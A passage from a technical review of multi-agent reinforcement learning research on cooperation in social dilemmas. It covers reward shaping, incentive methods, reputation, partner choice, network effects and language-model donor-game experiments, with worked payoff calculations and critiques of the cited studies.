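An agent's reward can also depend on how unequal the payoffs are. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics and used it to train agents. In a group of N agents where agent i earns rᵢ, its reward is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

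with both sums running over the co-players j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and the second when the agent itself is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula leaves the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection unchanged. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 5 − 5β, so cooperating with a cooperator is better if β exceeds 2/5. Cooperating with a defector yields −5α, which is always worse than the 1 from mutual defection. An agent with β above 2/5 therefore does best by matching its co-player, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. An owner risks less with such an agent than with a generous one, since its best reply to a defector is to defect. But if two such learners begin by defecting, neither has a reason to switch to cooperation while the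 other defects.

Hughes and colleagues tested the idea on groups of five in two grid games. In Cleanup, as in CleanUp-lite, cleaning lets apples grow but earns no reward. In Harvest, as in Commons Harvest, apples never return to a patch that the agents have picked bare. In both games an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compared running totals that gave older rewards less weight. Ordinary learners did badly in both games.

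In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean regularly, because clearing waste grows apples for the others, which is the quickest way to reduce a lead. The penalty for being behind did not help, because fines don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead brought a small improvement, but a single agent with the penalty for being behind got the whole group to harvest sustainably by fining those who took too much.

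The formula shows why that agent punishes. With α = 5, the value that worked best, the agent's reward under the formula falls by 5/4 for each point by which one co-player leads it. Fining a co-player who is 4 points ahead removes a penalty of 5. The agent loses 1 point by issuing the fine, and at most 3.75 more by falling 1 point further behind the other three. Punishing therefore raises its reward at once, even if the target never changes its behaviour. The group lost a large part of its harvest to the fines that kept this order.

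When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared. It seems to help mainly by giving agents an early warning. Overharvesting a patch reduces the agents' rewards only much later, when they can hardly connect the loss with what they did, whereas the penalty comes at the time. Hughes and colleagues also concede that agents with the penalty for being ahead are "quite exploitable", since groups did well in Cleanup only when most members had it.

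### Populations with different preferences

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who maximise their lead, prosocial people, who maximise the collective result, and altruists, who maximise what others get. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the concept into an angle, whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. Each agent has a target angle and receives

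own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|,

where k sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° asks for equal rewards, and 90° asks for everything to go to others.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. The table gives the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

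| Population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists produced a lot of reward but divided it unequally. They all wanted others to have the reward, but someone had to take it, so most became givers and a few became takers, much like the two learners at w = 1/2.

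McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of the mixed populations, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population's success there in Cleanup may come from milder altruism and not from the mixture. Mixing changed little at 45°, the only mean at which they trained both kinds of population. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median return in Harvest when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

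In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) drew a new random table at the start of each training episode to set how much of one another's reward the agents shared. Each agent saw a noisy version of the table and knew how noisy it was. An agent that cannot tell whether its co-player is a friend has to judge by what the co-player does. The small sequence models of Weis and colleagues also had to do this, because they did not know what kind of partner they faced.

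Baker then tested the agents without reward sharing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, they cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a permanent defector than against a permanent cooperator. Agents trained on selfish rewards always defected. Noise made the reciprocity more stable, and reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared all rewards equally and saw the table without noise. Training against earlier versions of the agents was also crucial.

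In another of Baker's games, five agents each choose a partner every round. A mutual choice gives both agents a reward of 2. If the choice is unreturned, the chooser loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents from the randomised training formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode. Reciprocity among some agents can also harm another. In a third game, three agents fight over food that can support only two, and the same training produced an alliance of two that shut out the third, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

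In all these studies, the designer chose the agents' preferences. Preferences can also evolve, and language models can be trained on moral rewards. The later section on whether training produces a cooperative aim covers both.

### Rewards that agents give each other

Another method, gifting, adds actions that let an agent give part of its own reward to another. Lupu and Precup introduced it in 2020, and Wang and colleagues studied it in a Stag Hunt where agents receive 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging whatever the other does, and −2, −6 or −10 for hunting alone. When the reward for hunting alone is −6, hunting is the better choice only if the other agent hunts with a probability above 7/8, so learners that start at random usually end up foraging.

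In a single round, giving a gift always lowers the giver's reward. Wang and colleagues proved that gifting therefore leaves the game's pure-strategy equilibria unchanged, and that nobody gives anything in them. Yet in a Stag Hunt, learners that could give gifts during training ended up hunting together more often. They explain that early gifts make hunting less risky. In a simultaneous game, a gift is worth the same to the recipient whichever action it takes, so gifts can change the course of learning but not which action is better. That is enough in a Stag Hunt, which already has a cooperative equilibrium, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which has none.

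A gift is more useful if the giver learns what it achieves. In LIO (learning to incentivize others), which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced, each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The function takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions, and outputs a reward for each of them. Training works on two levels:

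1. The agents play an episode. Each receives what the game pays plus what the others give it.
2. Each agent takes an ordinary policy-gradient step to raise that sum.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise what the game paid it in the second episode, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave in the first.

Finally, for each recipient, the agent multiplies the effect of its incentives on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy change on the agent's own return, then adds up the products. LOLA uses a similar product, but a LOLA agent can influence its co-player only through its own moves in the game, and it has to predict the co-player's learning step instead of waiting for it.

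Yang and colleagues worked through the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where cooperating always costs a player 1 and brings the other 2. Let c be the reward an agent gives for cooperation and d the reward it gives for defection. The recipient's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to

c − d − 1.

Because the giver gains 2 from the other's cooperation, every update raises c and lowers d. Once c exceeds d by more than 1, the recipient starts to cooperate more. Each agent does this to the other, so they converge on mutual cooperation.

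The proof leaves out the penalty for giving rewards, and the experiment on this game set the weight on that penalty to zero, so agents lost nothing by giving. The conclusion would still hold with the penalty included, because a giver would give up slightly more than 1 to gain 2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would give up slightly more than 2 to gain at least 3. But a large penalty makes learning harder, because it drives the incentives to zero before the recipients have had time to respond. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues set the weight at 0.0001.

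In the other test, the Escape Room, one agent can leave through a door and gain 10 if another pulls a lever, which loses the puller 1. Independent learners never succeeded. Learners with a plain "give reward" action succeeded in only some runs, because the giver benefits only in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from the reward. LIO agents came close to the maximum total reward, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Their combined return approached that of agents trained centrally to maximize the total.

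A LIO agent can reward others for cooperating without cooperating itself. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner took the incentives and cooperated, while the LIO agent, which received no such incentives, defected.

### Planners, contracts and fines

An outside planner can provide the rewards instead. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent watches two learners play and rewards or punishes them depending on the outcome. It chooses these rewards and punishments by anticipating how each learner will update. In the three games tested, the learners never reached mutual cooperation on their own, but they cooperated much more over 4,000 episodes with the planner. When the planner was then switched off for another 4,000 episodes, cooperation survived in some games but not in others. Equilibrium theory predicts such a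 difference, because agents that already hunt together in a Stag Hunt have no reason to stop when the planner stops intervening, whereas agents cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma do.

A binding contract requires someone to enforce it but no planner. Suppose two players agree that whoever defects pays the other f. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 5 − f, and cooperating with a defector yields f instead of 0. Any f above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, each prefers to sign, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives 1. Both then cooperate, so no payment is ever due. Baker points out that a contract over actions is hard to write in practice when cooperating takes a long and complicated series of them. Language models can write contracts in words, and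 the section on those models covers the tests.

Fines without a contract create a second dilemma, since the punisher loses reward while everyone benefits. In McKee and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents could punish each other but had no motive to do it well. Early in training they fined each other so often that their returns were negative. They then learned to stop fining, but never learned to cooperate. In Harvest, a penalty for earning less than others gave agents a motive to use punishment well.

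### Incentives that adjust to the payoffs

A fixed incentive that is large enough in one game may be too small in another. In MATE, an older method, agents exchange tokens of a set value. At payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice, and if all payoffs double, it must be worth at least 2. LIO has a similar weakness, since Yang and colleagues set the maximum incentive at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the other games so that incentives could outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. The social value orientation formula also has this weakness, because doubling every reward leaves the angles unchanged, so the penalty stays the same size while the rewards it has to outweigh double.

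The objection does not apply to every scheme. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 for w or the threshold for β.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, January 2026) presents DRIVE (dynamic reward incentives for variable exchange), which sets the size of each incentive from the agents' rewards. After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has sent.

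Suppose one player keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports 5, and the cooperator, whose average reward is 0, replies with −5. This swaps their rewards, because the defector now gets 5 − 5 = 0 and the cooperator gets 0 + 5 = 5. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns a reward of 3, while defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 1. Altmann and colleagues conclude that cooperation is dominant. Because the incentive is a difference between rewards, it grows and shrinks with them.

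The complete swap takes time, because the reply depends on an average. A defector receives roughly its co-player's average reward. If the two have cooperated for long, that average is 3, so the first defection yields about 3, the same as cooperating. The defector's reward falls towards 0 only as the exploitation continues. Leaving mutual defection is easier, because a player that cooperates alone after a long run of defection has an average of 1, so the difference is −4 and it receives about 4 instead of 1.

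The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and with four players, and a Harvest game with twelve, with 20 runs each. When rewards stayed constant, agents trained with DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the three larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. Altmann and colleagues then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise, a decay towards zero, a rise in steps, and a fading wave. The first three hardly affected cooperation under DRIVE. The wave briefly reduced it when rewards came close to zero, but it recovered. Agents trained with MATE cooperated much less in every case except the steady rise in Harvest, and sometimes less than learners without incentives. LIO maintained cooperation only in the four-player Coin Game.

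Inequity aversion also did badly in these tests, but changing payoffs cannot explain its failure in the prisoner's dilemma. Altmann and colleagues used β = 0.05, the value that had worked best in Hughes and colleagues' grid games, but cooperation in a single round with these payoffs requires β above 1/3.

All four changes also affected every agent in the same way. DRIVE compares one agent's reward directly with another's, so the rewards must be in the same unit. If only one agent's rewards were multiplied by ten, that agent would look like an exploiter however it behaved.

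### Estimating the co-player's interests

Most of these methods need to know what the co-players earn. Reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA) avoids this by having an agent use its own values as a stand-in. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, published it in October. The agent learns a value Q(own action, co-player's action) from its own rewards. It also trains a model that predicts how the co-player will respond to each action it might take. It then chooses actions by

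Q(own action, co-player's action) + w × Q(predicted response, own action).

The second term reverses the roles, so it estimates what the agent would get in the co-player's place. In a symmetric game this is what the co-player gets, so the formula amounts to the reward mixing described at the start of this section. Morri and colleagues used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs both thresholds for w are 1/3, so there is no range of w in which each agent wants to do the opposite of the other.

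When both players used RQA, they reached the highest total reward in the prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other, so each wants to go just below the other. RQA also worked when the two players had different payoffs ranked in the same order. QMIX, an algorithm that trains on the total reward, did not reach the highest total in any of the three games. Control over everyone's reward removes the conflict of interest, but the agents still have to find the cooperative behaviour.

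An agent that always follows this formula is easy to exploit, so Morri and colleagues added a second, hostile policy that subtracts the role-reversed term instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse the co-player's actions are for it than a cooperator's would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperation. The table shows the agent with and without the hostile policy against PPO, a standard policy-gradient learner. The switching agent learns at the same time as its co-player.

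| Game | Always cooperative: RQA's reward, PPO's reward | Total for two PPO learners | Total for PPO and switching RQA | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7, 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9, 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9, 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

Retaliation was less useful in CleanUp-lite, the small orchard game from the previous section. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14, compared with 18 when a PPO learner played with the always cooperative agent and 16 when it played with the switching agent, although the ranges over five runs overlap. The switching agent made its partner clean more, but it also tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. Players in this game mainly have to divide the work, and a partner frozen by a zap cannot clean.

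### Who has to agree

The methods differ in what an agent must know about the others, and in whose consent it needs.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reward mixing, inequity aversion, social value orientation | The co-players' rewards, throughout training |
| Baker's randomised sharing | Shared rewards in training, none afterwards |
| Gifting | A way to transfer reward |
| LIO | The others' actions, and either their policies or enough of their observations and rewards to model how they learn |
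| Outside planner | The players' actions, a forecast of their learning, and power over their rewards |
| DRIVE | Truthful reports from neighbours |
| RQA | The full state of the game and the co-player's actions; two players with the same options |

DRIVE does not solve the problem of separate owners. A defector that never reports its reward avoids the penalty and keeps its 5, while the cooperator is left with 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gives up the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. But the exchange changes only the rewards that agents learn from, so an owner who counts the game's original rewards loses nothing by opting out. A single false reply can also penalise an honest agent, a weakness that Altmann and colleagues acknowledge.

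Baker's training and RQA give owners a better reason to take part. An owner can run Baker's training alone, sharing rewards among copies of its own agent, and then release an agent that cooperates with cooperators and resists defectors. A switching RQA agent needs nothing from its co-player, and in the prisoner's dilemma its owner can expect a reward of about 3 per round against a PPO learner, whereas another PPO learner would get 1. Both kinds of agent are generous only conditionally, which protects them from exploitation. The evidence is still narrow. In the two-player game, Baker tested the agents only against copies of themselves and two fixed strategies. Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent against a single learning algorithm, which was not designed to shape it in return.

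## Partner choice, reputation and selection among strategies

A conditional cooperator earns little among defectors and a lot among other conditional cooperators. Its success therefore depends on how common each strategy is and on whether agents meet at random, choose their partners or stay with a few neighbours. A strategy can spread because successful players survive or others copy them, as in evolutionary models, or because agents learn it from their own rewards.

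### How many cooperators it takes

Suppose that everyone in a population plays either tit-for-tat or constant defection, in matches of ten rounds against random partners. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total, and the tit-for-tat player gets 9. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, its players outscore the defectors when

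30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

which simplifies to x > 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold is so low because a tit-for-tat player scores only 1 point less than a defector would against a defector, but 16 points more against another tit-for-tat player. For matches of n rounds it is 1/(2n − 3), which gives 1/3 for three rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred. In matches of two rounds, tit-for-tat never gets ahead.

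Below the threshold, selection removes tit-for-tat, so a lone newcomer cannot invade a population of defectors. A few newcomers can if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. While tit-for-tat players are rare, defectors score about 10, and a tit-for-tat player that plays a share p of its matches against other tit-for-tat players scores 30p + 9(1 − p). This exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. Partner choice and networks can raise p, and reputation has a similar effect because it directs help towards those who help.

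### Mistakes, forgiveness and the return of defectors

This calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability g, which stops the retaliation that a mistake sets off, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in the round of the defection. In the next round the opponent gets 0 instead of 3 unless forgiven, an expected loss of 3(1 − g). This loss cancels the gain if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A permanent defector gets 1 + 4g a round, so deterring one requires only g ≤ 1/2.

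When generous players forgive a defection with probability g = 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average. If each player errs in 1% of its moves, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two plain tit-for-tat players.

Generosity lowers a player's score when defectors are common. In a ten-round match without mistakes, a defector earns 26 against generous tit-for-tat, which earns 6. Generous players therefore outscore defectors only when they make up more than half of the population, compared with 6% for plain tit-for-tat. This fits the evolutionary simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, in which tit-for-tat first ended the dominance of defectors and a more generous strategy then replaced tit-for-tat.

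Selection can favor unconditional cooperation so much that defectors can invade. Unconditional cooperators can become common among tit-for-tat players by drift alone, and mistakes give them an advantage because they don't prolong the retaliation that a mistake sets off. A defector earns 50 from ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator and 14 from ten rounds with a tit-for-tat player, while players of those two types earn 30 from ten rounds with each other. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, a single defector outscores everyone else, and defection spreads. The unconditional cooperators die out first, because they earn 0 against a defector, while tit-for-tat players earn 9. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 1/17 of the population at that point, cooperation recovers and the cycle can start again.

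### Rules for reputation and for networks

Tit-for-tat works only if the same two players meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, players help those who have helped others. The usual model is the donor game, also called the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused to help, and let q be the probability of knowing the recipient's reputation. Over one turn in each role, a helper earns b − c. A player who never helps pays nothing but still receives b from donors who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

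qb > c.

If a donor loses 1 by helping and the recipient gains 2, reputation can sustain cooperation only if donors know more than half of the recipients' reputations. This assumes that records are accurate, that donors help recipients whose reputations they don't know, and that a bad reputation takes effect at once. If it takes effect later, donors must know more of the reputations. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even if all actions are public, cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game without a known end if the discount factor is at least c/b, the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

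The simplest record, the image score, rises when a player helps and falls when it refuses. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that it is vulnerable to the same cycle as tit-for-tat, because players who help everybody earn as much as those who discriminate. A player who refuses to help a defector also lowers its own score. Better norms take the recipient's reputation into account. If the only labels are "good" and "bad", eight kinds of norm can keep cooperation stable. All eight require players to refuse to help recipients with a bad reputation, and a good player who does so keeps its good reputation.

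In a network, players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose that each of them has k neighbours and that a cooperator pays c to give b to each one. From time to time a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of their own strategy. Because copies settle next door, a cooperator among these competitors has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. It therefore receives b more but pays kc, and cooperation spreads if

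b/c > k.

The rule assumes a large network in which payoffs have only a small effect on which player fills a vacancy. It also depends on the order of events. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, selection never favours cooperation if a successful player first reproduces and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) covered links of unequal strength by replacing k, the number of neighbours, with an effective number. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) reports that experiments seem to confirm the rule, but that participants did not imitate their more successful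 neighbours, so people may follow the rule for reasons other than those the model supposes.

Written in terms of c/b, the conditions look alike.

| What supports cooperation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Meeting the same partner again | c/b is at most d, the discount factor |
| Reputation | c/b is below q, the chance of knowing a reputation |
| A fixed network | c/b is below 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours |

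The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not fit this form exactly, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

### Learning to choose partners

These rules describe competition among fixed strategies. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) asked whether selfish Q-learners would learn to cooperate if they could choose their partners. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma that gave 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In each round, every agent saw only the latest move of each candidate and picked a partner, who could not refuse. An agent that defects on the cooperator it picked gets 4 from that game. An agent that cooperates, and is therefore also picked by another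 cooperator, gets 3 from each of two games, for a total of 6.

This incentive appears only after agents have learned to choose partners well. At first they chose badly, and nearly all learned to defect. By about episode 2,500 they had learned to pick cooperators in order to exploit them. From about episode 5,000 the victims began to retaliate, and exploitation declined. By episode 10,000 about 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome. The population stabilised after episode 15,000, with tit-for-tat as the most common strategy. Agents with random partners learned to defect and kept defecting.

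Tit-for-tat did not always earn the most. An agent that punished a defector had a defection as its latest move, so others avoided it. This weakness, which image scoring shares, helps explain why unconditional cooperators earned more at some stages, while tit-for-tat players kept the defectors in check. The result also depended on how much the agents explored. More exploration moved the population through the stages faster but led to less cooperation in the end. When agents explored too little, the population failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

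Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid where two neighbours played only if both wanted to. Agents learned to seek out cooperators. Cooperators formed clusters, and those at the edge tended to avoid the defectors outside. Longer memory helped sustain cooperation. When the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds kept cooperating, but cooperation fell from 64% to 19% among agents that saw only the current round.

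This worked only in a narrow range of payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave a payoff of 1, and as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose from 1.20 to 1.26, cooperation fell from 98.7% to 29.4%, even with the longer memory. The dilemma was also mild. Cooperating with a defector and mutual defection both gave a payoff of 0, so an agent facing a defector lost nothing by cooperating. The agents also learned from more than their own rewards, since during training each compared its payoff with the population's average payoff for the action it had not taken.

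### Learning what a reputation means

A good reputation benefits an agent only through other agents' judgements and later choices, so a learner can hardly connect the reward with the act that earned it. To address this, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, had an agent model how others act and judge, then differentiate through the whole chain from its own action to how others later treat it. In a population with fixed strategies that rewarded selective behaviour, the agent earned 99% of the payoff for full cooperation, while four comparison methods learned to treat everybody alike. When no pair could meet twice, the agent's share fell to 79%.

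That agent only had to fit into an existing system. Lin and colleagues note that in a 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and others, Q-learners with public reputations started to cooperate only when some agents among them had fixed strategies or when they received an additional reward.

COOPER, which Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, is meant to do without both. Every agent rates every other on a scale from −1 to 1, and nothing tells it that a high rating is good. It learns three things from the game's rewards alone:

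- a gossip module, which combines its ratings with those of its neighbours in a social network;
- a policy, which chooses an action based on the ratings;
- an experience module, which revises a co-player's rating after a game, based on the pair's last two games.

During training, the policy receives the revised rating as its input, so the reward signal reaches both rating modules.

Ten agents played a donation game in random pairs, with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. They shared ratings over a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have most of the links. They came to cooperate 73% of the time. Without the gossip module, they cooperated much less. Without the experience module, cooperation never emerged because nothing tied the ratings to what agents had done.

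COOPER also produced more cooperation than LOLA and Advantage Alignment, two of the shaping methods described earlier. This is weak evidence against shaping in general, because those methods received the ratings as ordinary inputs, without modules to process them. Song and colleagues suggest this is why they did badly.

The 73% depends heavily on the set-up, as the next table shows. Each row changes one condition.

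| Condition | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, honest gossip, all ratings start at 0 | 0.726 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |
| Agents may misreport their ratings | 0.47 |
| All ratings start at 1 | 0.38 |
| All ratings start at −1 | 0.56 |
| Ratings start at random values | 0.48 |

Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to spread through a larger network. But populations of all three sizes had the same number of training steps, so the larger ones may have needed more training.

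When all ten agents were linked to one another, they learned a strange norm. After cooperating with a partner, an agent lowered the partner's rating and defected next time. After defecting, it raised the rating and cooperated again. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 0.2, and mutual defection, which gives them 0. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defects one step early gets 0.5 and then −0.3, the same total as 0.2 and then 0. Yet in their two-player example, a partner who always defects would get 0.5 every other step, more than double what it would get by following the norm. This norm does not protect cooperation unless gossip adds a punishment that the example leaves out.

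### Network shape and identity labels

In COOPER's experiments, the network carried only gossip. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) used networks that determine who plays whom. Each of 32 Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the co-player's last move. The benefit of cooperation was five times the cost, so by the rule for networks, having fewer than five neighbours would favour cooperation.

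Two of the three network types roughly matched that prediction. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once more than 20% of the possible links existed, or about six neighbours per agent. Networks with hubs also showed more defection as links were added. The third type kept the average at four neighbours and varied only how many links were long-distance, but with many such links, mutual defection could exceed 90% of games.

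The rule for networks describes agents that imitate others, whereas these agents learned from their own rewards. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, which has a similar effect to lowering the discount factor. At these payoffs, reciprocity stops deterring defection when the discount factor falls below 0.2. Long-distance links shorten the paths between agents, so defection spreads through the population faster.

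In a second experiment, agents could choose any partner. In some populations, they also saw a number identifying each agent. When agents saw only the latest move, this label cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of games. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn than cooperators. A defector has to find only one agent that never retaliates and can use the label to return to it, while a cooperator attracts many partners and must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation in the labelled populations rose above 50% and no longer differed significantly from that in populations without labels. A longer record makes it easier for agents to respond to a partner's behaviour instead of its identity.

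In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, the harmful label revealed what kind of partner an agent faced. Son's label identifies individuals, including the easiest ones to exploit.

Without labels, longer histories delayed cooperation but made no significant difference to its final level. Agents that retaliate have some defections on their record, while unconditional cooperators have almost none, so a long record helps defectors pick their victims. The exploitation continues until most potential victims have learned to retaliate.

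### Strategies passed between language models

Agents can also inherit strategies as text. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had 12 copies of a language model play a donor game in which recipients got twice what donors gave up. Each agent wrote a strategy beforehand and never met the same partner twice. A donor saw how much the recipient had given to its last partner, how much that partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies based on the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations without changing the model's weights.

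Donations rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial donations must pass a threshold, as in the calculation for tit-for-tat, but five runs are too few to establish one. Letting agents spend resources to punish others helped Claude, which did so in 0.06% of encounters, and hurt Gemini, which did so in 14%.

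Donations may have risen because the model makes a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem by including a comparison condition without selection, but it uses a different game, whose rules the agents do not know.

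Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The objection has limited force, since Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be. Zhu and colleagues' experiment was not a replication, because its donation game had no known end and no generations. Recipients could send everyone a message about the donor. Six of the eight models never cooperated without these messages, but all eight cooperated in 60% to 100% of cases when messages were allowed. Models trained for reasoning mostly defected when they knew the game's length, even with messages.

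The norms that models apply to such reports also matter. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found most model families moving away from the image score towards a norm that excuses refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

### Common conditions and conflicting results

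Cooperation lasted in these studies when its benefits went mainly to cooperators and enough agents refused to cooperate with defectors. Both conditions depend on reliable information about past behaviour. Misreported ratings reduced cooperation under COOPER, and Claude's donations increased less when donors saw only one step of the recipient's history. Refusing to cooperate also harms the agent that does it when observers cannot tell punishment from unprovoked defection, as in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues.

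Remembering longer histories helped cooperation in Ren and Zeng's experiment but slowed it in Son's populations without labels. The difference may be due to whether agents could refuse a partner. Ren and Zeng's agents could use a neighbour's history to turn it away, whereas Son's agents had to play with whoever chose them, so a history was more useful to an exploiter looking for a victim. No study has varied the right to refuse and the length of the history together.

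The findings also conflict on how closely connected a population should be. Son and colleagues found more cooperation where paths between agents were long, while Song and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation in larger populations to long paths. Both can be right, because short paths spread defection when the network determines who plays whom, and spread warnings about defectors when the network carries gossip. In many real populations the same links serve both functions, and neither experiment shows which effect would then be stronger.

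## Whether learned cooperation carries over to unfamiliar partners

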